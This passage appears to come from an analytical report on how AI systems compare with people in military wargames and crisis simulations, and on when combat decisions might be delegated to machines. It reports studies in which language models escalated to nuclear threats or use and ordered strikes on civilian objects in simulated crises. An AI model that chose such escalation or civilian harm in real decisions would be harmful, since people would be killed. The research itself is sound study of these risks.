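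The result still has some practical value, because commanders sometimes face unfamiliar problems with too much to read, and software that retains every figure in the briefing could help them. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said some of the outputs were about "80% solutions" and used them as a starting point. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute.

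### Later battle-management trials

In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools from the first three DASH experiments in a two-week trial called MASH. Space Force personnel took part alongside Air Force crews, and four allied nations observed, according to EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. Combining the tools makes the test harder than DASH, because an error by the tool that selects targets can pass unnoticed into the plan another tool builds.

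Ohlund said in July that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). He gave no accuracy figures. In another DASH later in 2026, a Space Force officer was in charge of a mixed crew. The organisers collected data on the crew's workload, but ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* gives no scores comparing people with machines. The DASH-3 figures of 97 and 48 per cent therefore remain the main published comparison in the series.

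### Chinese contests between people and programs

Wargames can supply the opponent that DASH lacked. China has organised public contests between people and wargame programs since at least 2017. That year CASIA-Prophet, a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, reportedly won seven of eight games against finalists from a national wargaming competition. A program no better than its opponents would do at least that well about 3.5 per cent of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But with eight games spread over several players, each had little chance to learn how the program played, and the score does not show how it would handle a scenario it had not been built for.

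The contests have since grown into an online platform called MiaoSuan. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an archive of more than 400,000 games recorded there. More than 1,000 programs and tens of thousands of people from over 7,000 organisations have played on the platform, in 225 scenarios. Some battles involve three units a side, and others thirty or more.

Of the archives described here, this one is the closest wargame equivalent to Lichess's records of chess games. Researchers could use it to test whether a program predicts a novice's next order less accurately than an expert's, although players on a website risk nothing and may not behave like officers in a war. Yin and colleagues instead used the archive as a source of exam questions, and they do not report the overall results of games between people and programs.

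### WGSR-Bench and the reading of opponents

Yin and colleagues, most of whom work at the same institute, compared language models with about 150 people, from beginners to national-level players and instructors in military strategy. They wrote 1,208 questions in three groups. The first tests whether a player understands the position on the map, such as which side is stronger. The second tests whether a player understands the opponent, and the third asks for a plan. The table gives average scores out of 100.

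| Questions | People | Best language model | Other language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the position | 79.9 | 58.2 (Doubao-v1) | 26.4 to 44.0 |
| Understanding the opponent | 77.9 general, 85.7 professional, 85.5 elite | 49.1 (DeepSeek R1) | 45.9 and 47.9 |
| Making a plan | 45.0 average, 80.7 expert, 92.3 elite | 60.0 (GPT-4.1) | 30.0 to 56.9 |

The questions about opponents are the most relevant to modelling an enemy. In half of them, participants saw part of a player's record and judged whether the player sought or avoided risk, and preferred quick or long-term gains. In the other half, they were told these traits and chose the player's most likely next action. Even the general group, who had no special training, did far better than the models. For risk-seeking players, DeepSeek R1 chose the right action 31 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the general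 group.

DeepSeek R1 recognised 84 per cent of the players who preferred long-term gains, about as many as the professionals did, but only 45 per cent of those who preferred quick gains. A model that tends to answer "long-term" regardless of the player would produce this pattern, so the high score may not reflect any ability to recognise patient players.

The correct answers about these traits are also uncertain, because recorded moves seldom show why a player made them. The human participants may have scored high partly because they shared the researchers' idea of cautious play.

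The planning scores require even more caution because another language model, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, marked them, and a Qwen 2.5 model was also among those tested. The marking scheme rewarded clarity and completeness as well as sound strategy, and language models usually write more fully than hurried volunteers. GPT-4.1's 15-point lead over average participants may therefore reflect its writing as much as its planning. Experts still beat GPT-4.1 by more than 20 points.

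Yin and colleagues also had a language model play 16 scenarios against the platform's demonstration programs. The model set aims, and fixed rules turned them into orders. It won between 5 and 65 per cent of games, depending on the scenario. In one scenario it won every game when the program played Blue and none when the program played Red. Its 50 per cent average in that scenario probably reflects a large advantage for one side rather than an even contest.

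These language models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores don't show what current models can do. The design is still useful because it tests understanding of an opponent separately from planning, and match results can't separate the two.

### Learning and scripted programs in combat simulations

Ataraxos learned to beat a Stratego champion by playing against itself, but this approach has been less successful in military simulations. Black (US Marine Corps Warfighting Lab) and Darken (Naval Postgraduate School) wrote in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) that programs trained by trial and error had not yet outperformed people or hand-written programs in combat simulations that support wargaming. They blame the number of possible situations, which grows so fast with the size of the battle that methods effective in small scenarios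 often perform poorly in large ones.

A trained manager chooses one of 49 areas of the map for a group of three units, and hand-written rules move the units there and decide what they shoot at. The manager chooses again only when all its surviving units have arrived, so it has far fewer decisions to learn. The paper reports that this combination performed significantly better. The rules also make the units more predictable, which helps anyone, including an opponent, understand the program.

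### NATO's Rasputitsa pilot

On 28 November 2025 NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway ran Frontlines of Rasputitsa, its first wargame experiment with AI. (*Rasputitsa* is Russian for the muddy season when roads become impassable.) The centre wanted to know whether language models could apply the rules, help players, control one side and write scenarios.

The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases. In the first, an AI played an entire game alone. It told a coherent story but made "critical procedural failures". In the second, people played with the AI's help, and it explained the rules well but applied them inaccurately. For the third, the designers rewrote the rules in a more structured form, and the AI's compliance and rulings both improved significantly.

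The centre gives no scores and does not compare the AI with a human player or umpire, so the pilot cannot show which was better. Results may also have improved in the third phase partly because the people had already played once with the AI. The first result is a reason to be wary of judging a machine player by its account of a game, since the account can make sense even if a tank battalion has moved twice as far as the rules allow.

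### The Marine Corps tournament

The US Air Force plans to use AI for both its own forces and the enemy's in its wargames. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, said on 30 November 2026 that his staff did not really know how to represent the fog of war, the uncertainty in which commanders act. He suggested that AI models of individual commanders might help, and warned that "Adversaries may think differently than we do" (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). China is especially hard to model because it has fought no recent major regional war that analysts could learn from.

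The next day, Marine Corps University opened a tournament in which people play against an AI enemy in the professional edition of Command, a commercial simulation of air and sea combat. One of the two scenarios is a battle between two carrier strike groups, and the other involves a swarm of drones. The AI comes from Strategy Robot, a company founded by Tuomas Sandholm, who helped create the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus. According to the official announcement, quoted in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026), the AI will anticipate players' actions and adjust its strategy during the game.

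Players come from the US armed forces, allied militaries, and the Defense Department's civilian staff and contractors. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the university selects them based on their wargaming experience, interest and professional goals, and prefers people who already know the software. They may play the AI many times if enough software licences are available. A player must complete at least five games in each scenario to qualify for the final standings. The organisers average the player's five highest scores in each scenario and combine the two averages.

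This rule favours people who play often. Suppose a player never improves, and their scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The table shows what their five best games would average.

| Games played in a scenario | Expected average of the five best |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50 |
| 10 | 57 |
| 20 | 62 |
| 30 | 64 |

Someone who averages 60 but has time for only five games would therefore usually finish behind a weaker player who plays twenty. That may suit a tournament meant to encourage practice, but it makes the standings an unreliable measure of skill.

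The rule is even less suitable for judging whether people or the machine are stronger. If games were scored only as wins or losses, a player who won one game in five would more likely than not have at least five wins after 25 games. That player's best five games would all be wins, although the machine had probably won about 20 of the 25. To compare the two sides, the organisers would have to publish every game, including those that players abandoned.

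High scores could still show that the machine can be beaten. One excellent result might be luck, but five by the same person in few attempts would suggest a real weakness, especially if other players could repeat the method. Players who lose at first but win regularly after a month have probably learned how the machine behaves. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for flaws in Ataraxos, and these players have four months. The meaning of any score will also depend on whether the machine receives exact positions, as the AlphaDogfight program did, or only what its simulated sensors detect.

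A language model will help players review their games and look for patterns in their decisions. The US Naval War College tried related tools in Global 21, a wargame with over 700 participants, where analysts compared an AI system's findings with their own. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, report that such tools can have trouble recognising which player decisions mattered. A model with that problem might attribute a Marine's defeat to the last missile exchange when the mistake was sending the scout aircraft the wrong way two hours earlier.

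The tournament runs until 1 April 2027, so there is no final result yet.

### Marines against a detection system

The clearest story of troops outwitting a military AI system is an anecdote with no published data behind it. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, heard it from a DARPA official and retells it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). For six days, engineers trained the system to detect people as a group of Marines walked around. On the seventh day, eight Marines started at a distance and tried to touch the system without being detected.

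All eight participants evaded the system, which had learned to recognise walking people, because none of them looked like a person walking. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box and giggled as they approached. Another stripped branches from a fir tree and walked along disguised as the tree.

The Marines knew what the system was for and had watched the engineers train it, advantages an enemy might not have. The story also doesn't include how often the system detected people who approached normally, and people may have embellished the story in retelling it. The engineers could have added boxes and somersaults to the training data, much as KataGo's developer added rings of stones, but that would have covered only the tricks the Marines had already tried.

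## Language models and human experts in crisis wargames

In a crisis wargame, players act as leaders or their advisers and decide how far to go as a confrontation grows. There is usually no agreed winner. The DASH assessors could check whether a plan was workable, but experts can disagree about whether a threat in a crisis game was firm or reckless, and nobody can see what would have happened without it. To find out whether a language model can stand in for a human player, researchers have to give people the same role and compare their choices with the model's.

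Little research exists on this subject. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened almost 80,000 records of work published since 2018, mostly by title and abstract. They found 12 papers that tested AI systems on foreign-policy decisions or close substitutes for them.

### A fictional crisis near Taiwan

For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame about a fictional crisis with national security experts, then had language models simulate teams playing the same game. In the scenario, set in 2026, a US carrier strike group near the Taiwan Strait faces many small Chinese militia boats. Players act as members of the US National Security Council. The president gives them three priorities, in order of importance: protect the lives of US service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis.

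In the first move, each team recommends when US forces may open fire and how they may use a new AI weapon. The seven possible actions range from holding fire whatever the consequences to firing at Chinese vessels that come close. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training.

By the second move, the president has let the weapon fire automatically, regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire has caused Chinese casualties. The team learns that China wants either to escalate or to keep the status quo. The team can choose among 14 responses, including diplomacy, economic punishment, cyber operations, a military draft and an invasion.

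A team's choices in the first move had no effect on the second, and people and models never played each other. The game therefore shows how each responds to a fixed script, but not how either would respond to an enemy who reacts to their moves.

The conference version of *Human vs. Machine* covers two models and 107 experts in 21 teams. An expanded version covers three models and 214 experts in 48 teams. The figures below come from the expanded version unless stated otherwise. The experts had worked in universities, intelligence, the armed forces or government, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the group leaned towards a US perspective.

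To simulate a team, the researchers gave a single model the scenario and a list of six players, with details such as age, gender, education and expertise. For each move, the model generated the whole team's discussion, about 1,050 words long, and then the team's choices. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played 80 games, with ten simulated teams facing each of the eight combinations of weapon accuracy, crew training and Chinese intentions.

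### Where the models and the experts agreed

GPT-3.5, the oldest and least capable of the three models, matched the human teams on the most actions. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often GPT-3.5 and the teams chose 16 of the 21 actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. In the conference version, which had fewer human teams, the figures were 13 for GPT-3.5 and 8 for GPT-4.

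These counts make the agreement look more certain than it is. If the human teams chose an action in half their games, a model's rate would have to differ by about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant, given 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, so a model that chose the action in 60 per cent of its games would count as a match.

A model can also match how often people choose each action without matching the combinations they choose. If half the human teams defended and started a draft while the other half did neither, a model that decided on each action by a separate coin toss would match both rates. But about half its teams would choose one action without the other, which no human team did. Lamparth and colleagues compared whole sets of choices and found considerable overlap between models and people, but they compressed 21 yes-or-no choices into a two-dimensional plot, which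 hides many differences.

The models and people differed consistently on some actions. In the first move, all three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than people did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon select targets while a person decided when to fire. In the second move, all three chose more often than people to increase defence production. The models also differed from one another, with GPT-3.5 favouring a draft, GPT-4 domestic intelligence, and GPT-4o clandestine or special operations. A wargame's sponsor could therefore get different advice by changing only the model.

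When the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often (by 17 percentage points in the conference version), even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. It may have given most weight to the first priority, protecting American lives. GPT-4 did not fire more often but became less likely to choose two of the options for holding fire.

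### Discussions without disagreement

The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed. They usually named an option, gave arguments for and against it, and largely ignored the previous speaker. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted when they told the models that players had to discuss the options to reach agreement. The discussions improved with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but an organiser would still learn little from them about how a cautious diplomat wins over a hawkish general.

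Simulating a discussion also changed the models' decisions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose more aggressive actions after longer discussions, which brought them closer to the human teams. But longer discussions also led all three models, including GPT-4o, to choose more actions in total, which took them further from the human teams, and GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the humans.

The measure of aggressiveness is crude. Lamparth and colleagues counted a team's aggressive actions, subtracted its de-escalatory ones, and adjusted for the total number of actions. They classed 12 of the 14 actions in the second move as aggressive, including defending, gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo. A team that defends its ships and gathers intelligence therefore gets the same score as one that invades and starts a draft. They call the classification subjective and use it only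 to compare players.

### Players described as pacifists and sociopaths

A simulated player has to behave like the person it represents. The researchers first changed the mix of ages, professions and other traits in the simulated teams, which made no significant difference to any action. They then described a team's members as all strict pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths. The choices of all three models still did not change significantly in either move.

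Playing a pacifist and a sociopath alike is a serious weakness in a wargame opponent. The US Air Force's head of studies has suggested that AI models of individual commanders might help in its wargames, but a model with this weakness cannot represent an individual commander. However, one model wrote the lines for all six players in the test, and Lamparth and colleagues note that giving each player a separately trained model might work better.

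The human teams' behaviour also varied more with their earlier decisions. The table gives the probability that a team acted aggressively in the second move, given how it had acted in the first.

| Players | After an aggressive first move | After a de-escalatory first move | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 94% | 65% | 29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% | 13 |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% | 26 |
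| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% | 14 |

All the rates are high, partly because the researchers classed so many second-move actions as aggressive, so the differences between the rates are more informative. A human team that began with restraint was much more likely to remain restrained than one simulated by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern than the newer GPT-4o did.

Much stronger models have appeared since, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. Newer models do respond to at least one part of a role, the country they are advising. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same crises, varying the country that had to decide. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. When they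 advised China, a quarter of the answers that the researchers reviewed by hand mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The models evidently draw on what they have learned about each country. Without North Korean officials' answers to the same questions, the result does not show whether the models had learned an accurate picture or a stereotype.

### A newer comparison with people

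*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared several models with human participants in geopolitical simulations. Both the models and the humans chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Mistral's model escalated most and Qwen's least, and the human participants fell between the two. In political decisions, most models, like the human participants, favoured diplomacy, summits and coordination.

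If a scenario gets more dangerous between rounds, players who reason quite differently may all respond with stronger measures, so the shared rise in severity is limited evidence that they reason alike. The differences among the models matter more to a wargame organiser, because replacing people with Mistral's model would have produced a steeper escalation than replacing them with Qwen's.

### Escalation in games without a human group

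The worry that machines turn to nuclear weapons sooner than people do is older than language models. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) is a history of political and military wargaming at RAND in the 1950s. As Lamparth and colleagues summarise it, early US attempts to replace human players with computer models made play more "rational" but also led to more use of nuclear weapons. The assumed reason was that computers lacked moral values and human empathy.

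Several recent studies have let language models play both sides of a crisis. These studies can show what models do and how models differ from one another, but none of those described below has a human comparison group, so they cannot show that models escalate more than people would in the same game.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models act for fictional nations. According to Jensen and colleagues, most models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

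*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) looked instead at which targets models chose. In 90 simulated crises, all three models tested ordered strikes on civilian objects. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per crisis and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. An index of simulated civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The study compares the models only with each other, so it doesn't show whether human officers would also accept more harm as a crisis wore on.

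### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once.

Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, which Payne had scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. The models received descriptions of the options but not the scores. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and notified only the side whose action it had changed.

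In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use. In 76 per cent, at least one side reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's less extreme choices into it. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, and the mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line.

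The 95 per cent figure may overstate how often the models used tactical weapons. It counts any action scored 450 or above, which includes a strategic nuclear threat (850) and a final nuclear warning (950). A side that jumped directly to one of these would count as having used tactical weapons, although it had only made a threat. The accidents also pushed some actions higher than the players intended.

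The games gave the models strong reasons to fight. In some briefings, the player was a declining power whose rivals were watching for weakness, or had an opportunity that might not come again. Every game ended with a winner. People told to win such a game might also use nuclear weapons far more often than real leaders have, because destroying an imaginary city has no real consequences for them.

Deadlines had a large effect. In the open-ended scenarios, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 per cent of its appearances and never beat another model. In the scenarios with deadlines, it reached that level every time and won 75 per cent of its games. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

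### How well the models predicted each other

Payne's games also tested how well the models predicted their opponents' moves. In the open-ended games, Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne considers the models generally accurate, but the uneven scale makes this hard to judge. An error of 100 points may be a single step near the top, while near the bottom only 80 points separate returning to the starting line from major conventional operations.

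The models made their worst errors when an opponent broke with its past behaviour. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of failing resolve. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 made a strategic nuclear threat and won. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out, shortly before losing to it.

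The opponent's restraint in the early turns poorly predicted its behaviour in the last turn because its situation had changed. A human commander's record could mislead in the same way if he had never fought with his government about to fall. All the opponents were language models, so the errors do not show how well the models would have predicted people.

### Nuclear threats in single questions

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, found much less nuclear use. They asked eight models single multiple-choice questions instead of running whole crises. In 76 escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers with either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, and each model chose nuclear use in less than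 2 per cent of its answers.

These rates conflict with Payne's less than they appear to, because each game contains many decisions. His games averaged about 16 turns, with two players each making a choice every turn. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of all games would include it. Choices in a crisis are not independent, since one strike makes another more likely, but even a low rate per decision can produce a high rate per game. This effect alone would not raise the rate to 95 per cent.

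The models' answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers collected no human answers, and five human experts might disagree just as much. Even if they did, the causes could differ, since people disagree because of their training, temperament and loyalties, while a model's answers to an identical question vary because it generates words partly at random.

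### Training text or game objectives

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie attribute the escalation to the models' training data. Books and papers on nuclear strategy contain a great deal about coercion and deterrence, and comparatively little about de-escalating a crisis. A model trained on them would have many more examples of escalation to follow.

League and Dawson questioned this explanation in an essay published by War on the Rocks in September 2026. They ran a game in which two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, have a long and bitter border dispute. The players set their own aims and wrote their moves freely. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Nuclear use followed only when Red was explicitly instructed to settle the dispute on its own terms. League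 and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than the model's disposition.

League and Dawson ran each case only a few times, and they say their results are not conclusive. If nuclear use occurred in 95 per cent of games like theirs, three games in a row without it would happen about once in 8,000 attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain why their results differ from Payne's. But if the true rate were 50 per cent, the same run would happen once in eight attempts. Their results are therefore good evidence that models do not always escalate, but so few games are weak evidence of how often they do.

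Several other experiments changed one thing at a time, or nearly so. The table sets them beside League and Dawson's.

| Study | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| League and Dawson | Red received an explicit goal | Nuclear use, after none in the earlier cases |
| Payne | GPT-5.2 played scenarios with deadlines | Its rate of reaching the tactical nuclear level rose from 17% to 100% |
| Payne | Different models played the same alliance scenario | The highest step ranged from 125 (nuclear signalling) to 850 (a strategic nuclear threat) |
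| Jensen and colleagues | Different models answered the same questions | Nuclear options ranged from 8% to 23% of answers |
| Jensen and colleagues | The models advised North Korea instead of the United States | Nuclear options rose from 10% to 31% on average |
| Jensen and colleagues | The question mentioned a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike | The change ranged from −1 to +8 percentage points, depending on the model |

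Training text alone cannot explain why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently in the two kinds of scenario, because its training was the same in both. Different models also behaved differently in the same alliance scenario, which objectives alone cannot explain. The two causes may work together. An instruction to win a dispute could lead a model to imitate the strategists in its training text, while a model trained on different text might pursue the same goal by offering a trade.

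Emery's history gives some support to the objectives explanation. The early computer players were not trained on strategic writing, yet they also used nuclear weapons more than human players did. Their designers had to specify what counted as success, and a program that chooses moves only by those criteria will not avoid nuclear weapons for any reason the designers left out.

Payne offers further possibilities. Models do not feel the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Training that rewards answers people approve of may have made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until a deadline made defeat certain, though he says this cannot be proved from outside OpenAI. People may also be less restrained than they seem, since there have been only a few severe nuclear crises, all of which ended without nuclear use.

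### An experiment that could separate the causes

League and Dawson's game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Its players had no set goals, and they wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. A better experiment would vary these features separately. Some players would get no goal, some would be told to win the dispute, and others would be told to avoid war. Within each group, half would write their own moves and half would choose from a list.

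A small test by Jensen and colleagues provides a little evidence about how lists of options affect models' choices. They repeated a sample of their questions with an added option, "None of the above", which let the models propose something else. In escalation questions, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time. Across all four kinds of nuclear-policy question, they proposed 40 alternatives, and at least one of two expert readers judged 28 of these closest to the model's usual answer. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. A list may therefore push models slightly towards force, but the sample is small. Payne's models did have ways out on their list, and they ignored eight of them.

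To test the effect of training text, researchers could train one copy of a model further on detailed accounts of crises that ended in compromise, and a second copy on the same amount of unrelated text. The second copy would show whether extra training of any kind changes play. Comparing products from different companies is not enough, because they also differ in size, design and later training. If the first copy escalated much less than the second when both were told to win, training text would be an important cause of escalation. If both escalated only when told to win, the objective would matter more.

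Human teams should play at least some of the same versions. If experts ordered to settle the dispute on Red's terms used nuclear weapons as often as the models did, the instruction would explain the escalation and the models would be imitating people well. If the experts refused or looked for a compromise, something about the models would be responsible for the escalation.

About 40 games in each condition would usually be enough to tell a 20 per cent rate of nuclear use from a 50 per cent rate. Testing every combination of three kinds of goal, two ways of choosing moves and two trained copies would therefore take 480 games. Models could play them quickly, but human teams could cover only one or two conditions. Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 experts, who formed 48 teams.

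### The oddness of individuals and groups

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play the way experts do in matrix wargames, where players argue for the actions they propose. She thinks that even a model that reproduced human actions and reasoning would fail to capture how strange people are, individually and in groups.

Her examples include a player who may arrive with a grudge against the organiser or a liking for another player. People also forget things, in patterns that nobody understands well enough to copy, and even a well-informed expert knows far less than a language model has read. A model playing a tired minister at the end of a long crisis might recall a treaty clause that the minister would have forgotten, and so find a way out that the real government would miss.

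*Human vs. Machine* supports part of this objection. The simulated teams hardly argued, and extreme descriptions of their members made no significant difference. But these were shortcomings of particular models, and later models may not share them. Besides comparing averages, researchers can measure variety by checking whether a model's teams produce as many different decisions as human teams do, including the rare ones.

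Some human quirks can be left out of a wargame without loss. A player's grudge against the organiser, for example, has no bearing on a war with China. A single game with human players also captures only the quirks of those who attended, so an organiser who runs it once may mistake one forceful participant's views for a general tendency. Cohen responds to calls for repeated games by pointing out that good designers treat a wargame as a costly, one-time investigation of how people reach decisions, in which the outcome may matter least.

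### What repeated games can and cannot add

League and Dawson want to use language models in analytic wargames, which are designed like experiments to test a specific claim. Human players differ in background, mood and health, and an organiser can seldom run enough games to average out these differences. Models can play hundreds of games in hours, and the organiser can change one sentence of the briefing and keep everything else fixed. This makes models useful for finding a broken rule or an overlooked course of events before people play.

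More games do not correct a model's bias. If an organiser uses the average result of n model games to estimate what people would do, the expected squared error is

b² + σ²/n,

where b is the difference between the model's true average and people's, and σ² is the variance from game to game. Repetition shrinks only the second term.

Suppose people would use nuclear weapons in 10 per cent of games and a model would do so in 30 per cent. An estimate of the human rate would typically be off by about 25 percentage points if it came from ten model games, about 20 if it came from 1,000, and 9 or 10 if it came from ten human games. If the model's rate were 13 per cent instead, an estimate from 1,000 model games would typically be off by about 3 points, much better than one from ten human games. The organiser cannot know which case applies without running some human games for comparison.

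League and Dawson accept that repetition alone cannot reveal a bias and that models need checking against something else. They also argue that machine players are worth studying for their own sake, because people and AI systems may make decisions together in future. But they agree with Panda and Reddie that games played only by models reveal far more about the models than about how people would fight. An organiser therefore has to be clear about whose decisions a game is meant to study.

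Judging how well a model plays an adversary is harder than judging how well it plays one's own side. Lamparth's experts played only the American side, so their choices cannot be used to judge whether a model plays a Chinese leader well. Wargame organisers usually cannot recruit Chinese generals, so they ask their own officers or analysts to play the enemy. The alternative to a model is therefore an American's impression of a Chinese general, which may also be poor. A fair first test would compare how well the model and the American predict decisions that the Chinese government actually made, using cases too recent to be in the model's training data.

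## What the evidence implies for delegating combat decisions

Delegation means letting a machine make and carry out a decision without a person approving it first. Navies have done this for decades with ships' close-range defensive guns, which can fire at an incoming missile on their own once the crew switches them to automatic. Few people would let the same software decide how to respond to a foreign patrol boat. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that debates about military AI should always specify the kind of system, because an objection to one often does not apply to another. Evidence that one system works also often does not apply to another.

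### When success in a game carries over to combat

Machines' results in games suggest five conditions under which a game result is likely to hold in combat, though nobody has tested these conditions as a set.

The rules must be known, so that the machine can consider everything either side might do. The machine also needs an accurate simulator because, as Goodman and colleagues point out, the most impressive results in games all came from programs that learned from many simulated games. People must agree on what counts as success. The two sides' interests must be directly opposed, since the minimax guarantee applies only to two-player zero-sum games. The machine's designers also need enough feedback from real use to find and correct errors.

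Small errors in a simulator can badly mislead a program, because training selects whatever scores best. Suppose 100 tactics would each win half of all real fights, but the simulator's estimate of each win rate is off at random, typically by 5 percentage points. The program will choose the tactic with the highest estimate, which will appear to win about 62 or 63 per cent of the time but will still win only half of real fights.

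Combat provides little feedback on how reliable a system is. To be 95 per cent sure that a system fails less than 1 per cent of the time, testers need about 300 trials without a failure, and the trials have to resemble the attacks the system will face. A chess program can play 300 games in minutes, but an air-defence unit may never face 300 real missiles.

Some systems have succeeded in games that don't meet all five conditions. Cicero did well with the help of human data in Diplomacy, where players' interests partly overlap. Meeting all five conditions does not guarantee safety. Go meets them, and people still beat KataGo with the circular attack.

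| Condition | Intercepting an incoming missile | Manoeuvring in air combat | Choosing a course of action | Answering an ambiguous move in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known rules | Mostly, since physics limits the missile's path | Mostly, though enemy weapons may hold surprises | No, the enemy can do things no planner listed | No |
| Accurate simulator | Good for flight, weaker for decoys and jamming | Good for flight, weaker for sensors and pilots' decisions | Good for fuel and distance, poor for enemy decisions | None |
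| Agreed measure of success | Yes, if it really is an enemy missile | Mostly, in wartime | Partly, and orders may change | No |
| Directly opposed interests | Yes | Yes in wartime, not in a peacetime encounter | Mostly, but allies and civilians also matter | No, both sides lose from an unwanted war |
| Enough feedback | Test shots, but few real attacks | Many simulated fights and some mock ones | Little, and slow to arrive | Almost none |

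Missile interception meets the conditions best, but only if the target is in fact a missile. In March 2003 a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British inquiry, the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The machine was good at hitting targets, but the fatal error was in identifying this one, and simulated flight paths give little help with identification.

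Similarly, software has flown the X-62A in close mock air combat, but pilots also have to decide whether to fight at all. When two fighters meet over disputed water, for example, each pilot may only want to escort the other away.

DASH showed that software can quickly produce workable courses of action, but these were not tested against an enemy. A crisis meets none of the five conditions, so a machine's record in strategy games is almost no evidence of how well it would handle a crisis.

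### The case for delegation

Speed is the strongest argument for delegating combat decisions to machines. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers 30 kilometres in about 44 seconds. If eight arrive together and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, approving them all takes 80 seconds, by which time the ship has been hit. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a US targeting manual revised in April 2026 says the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems. The manual also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

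Delegation can also keep a weapon working when its operator loses contact. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that most of today's drones need a continuous link to a person, which jamming, hills or distance can cut. One small attack drone may occupy three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. The paper is less clear about how well autonomous drones work. It says that nobody has fielded a drone that can do everything alone, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

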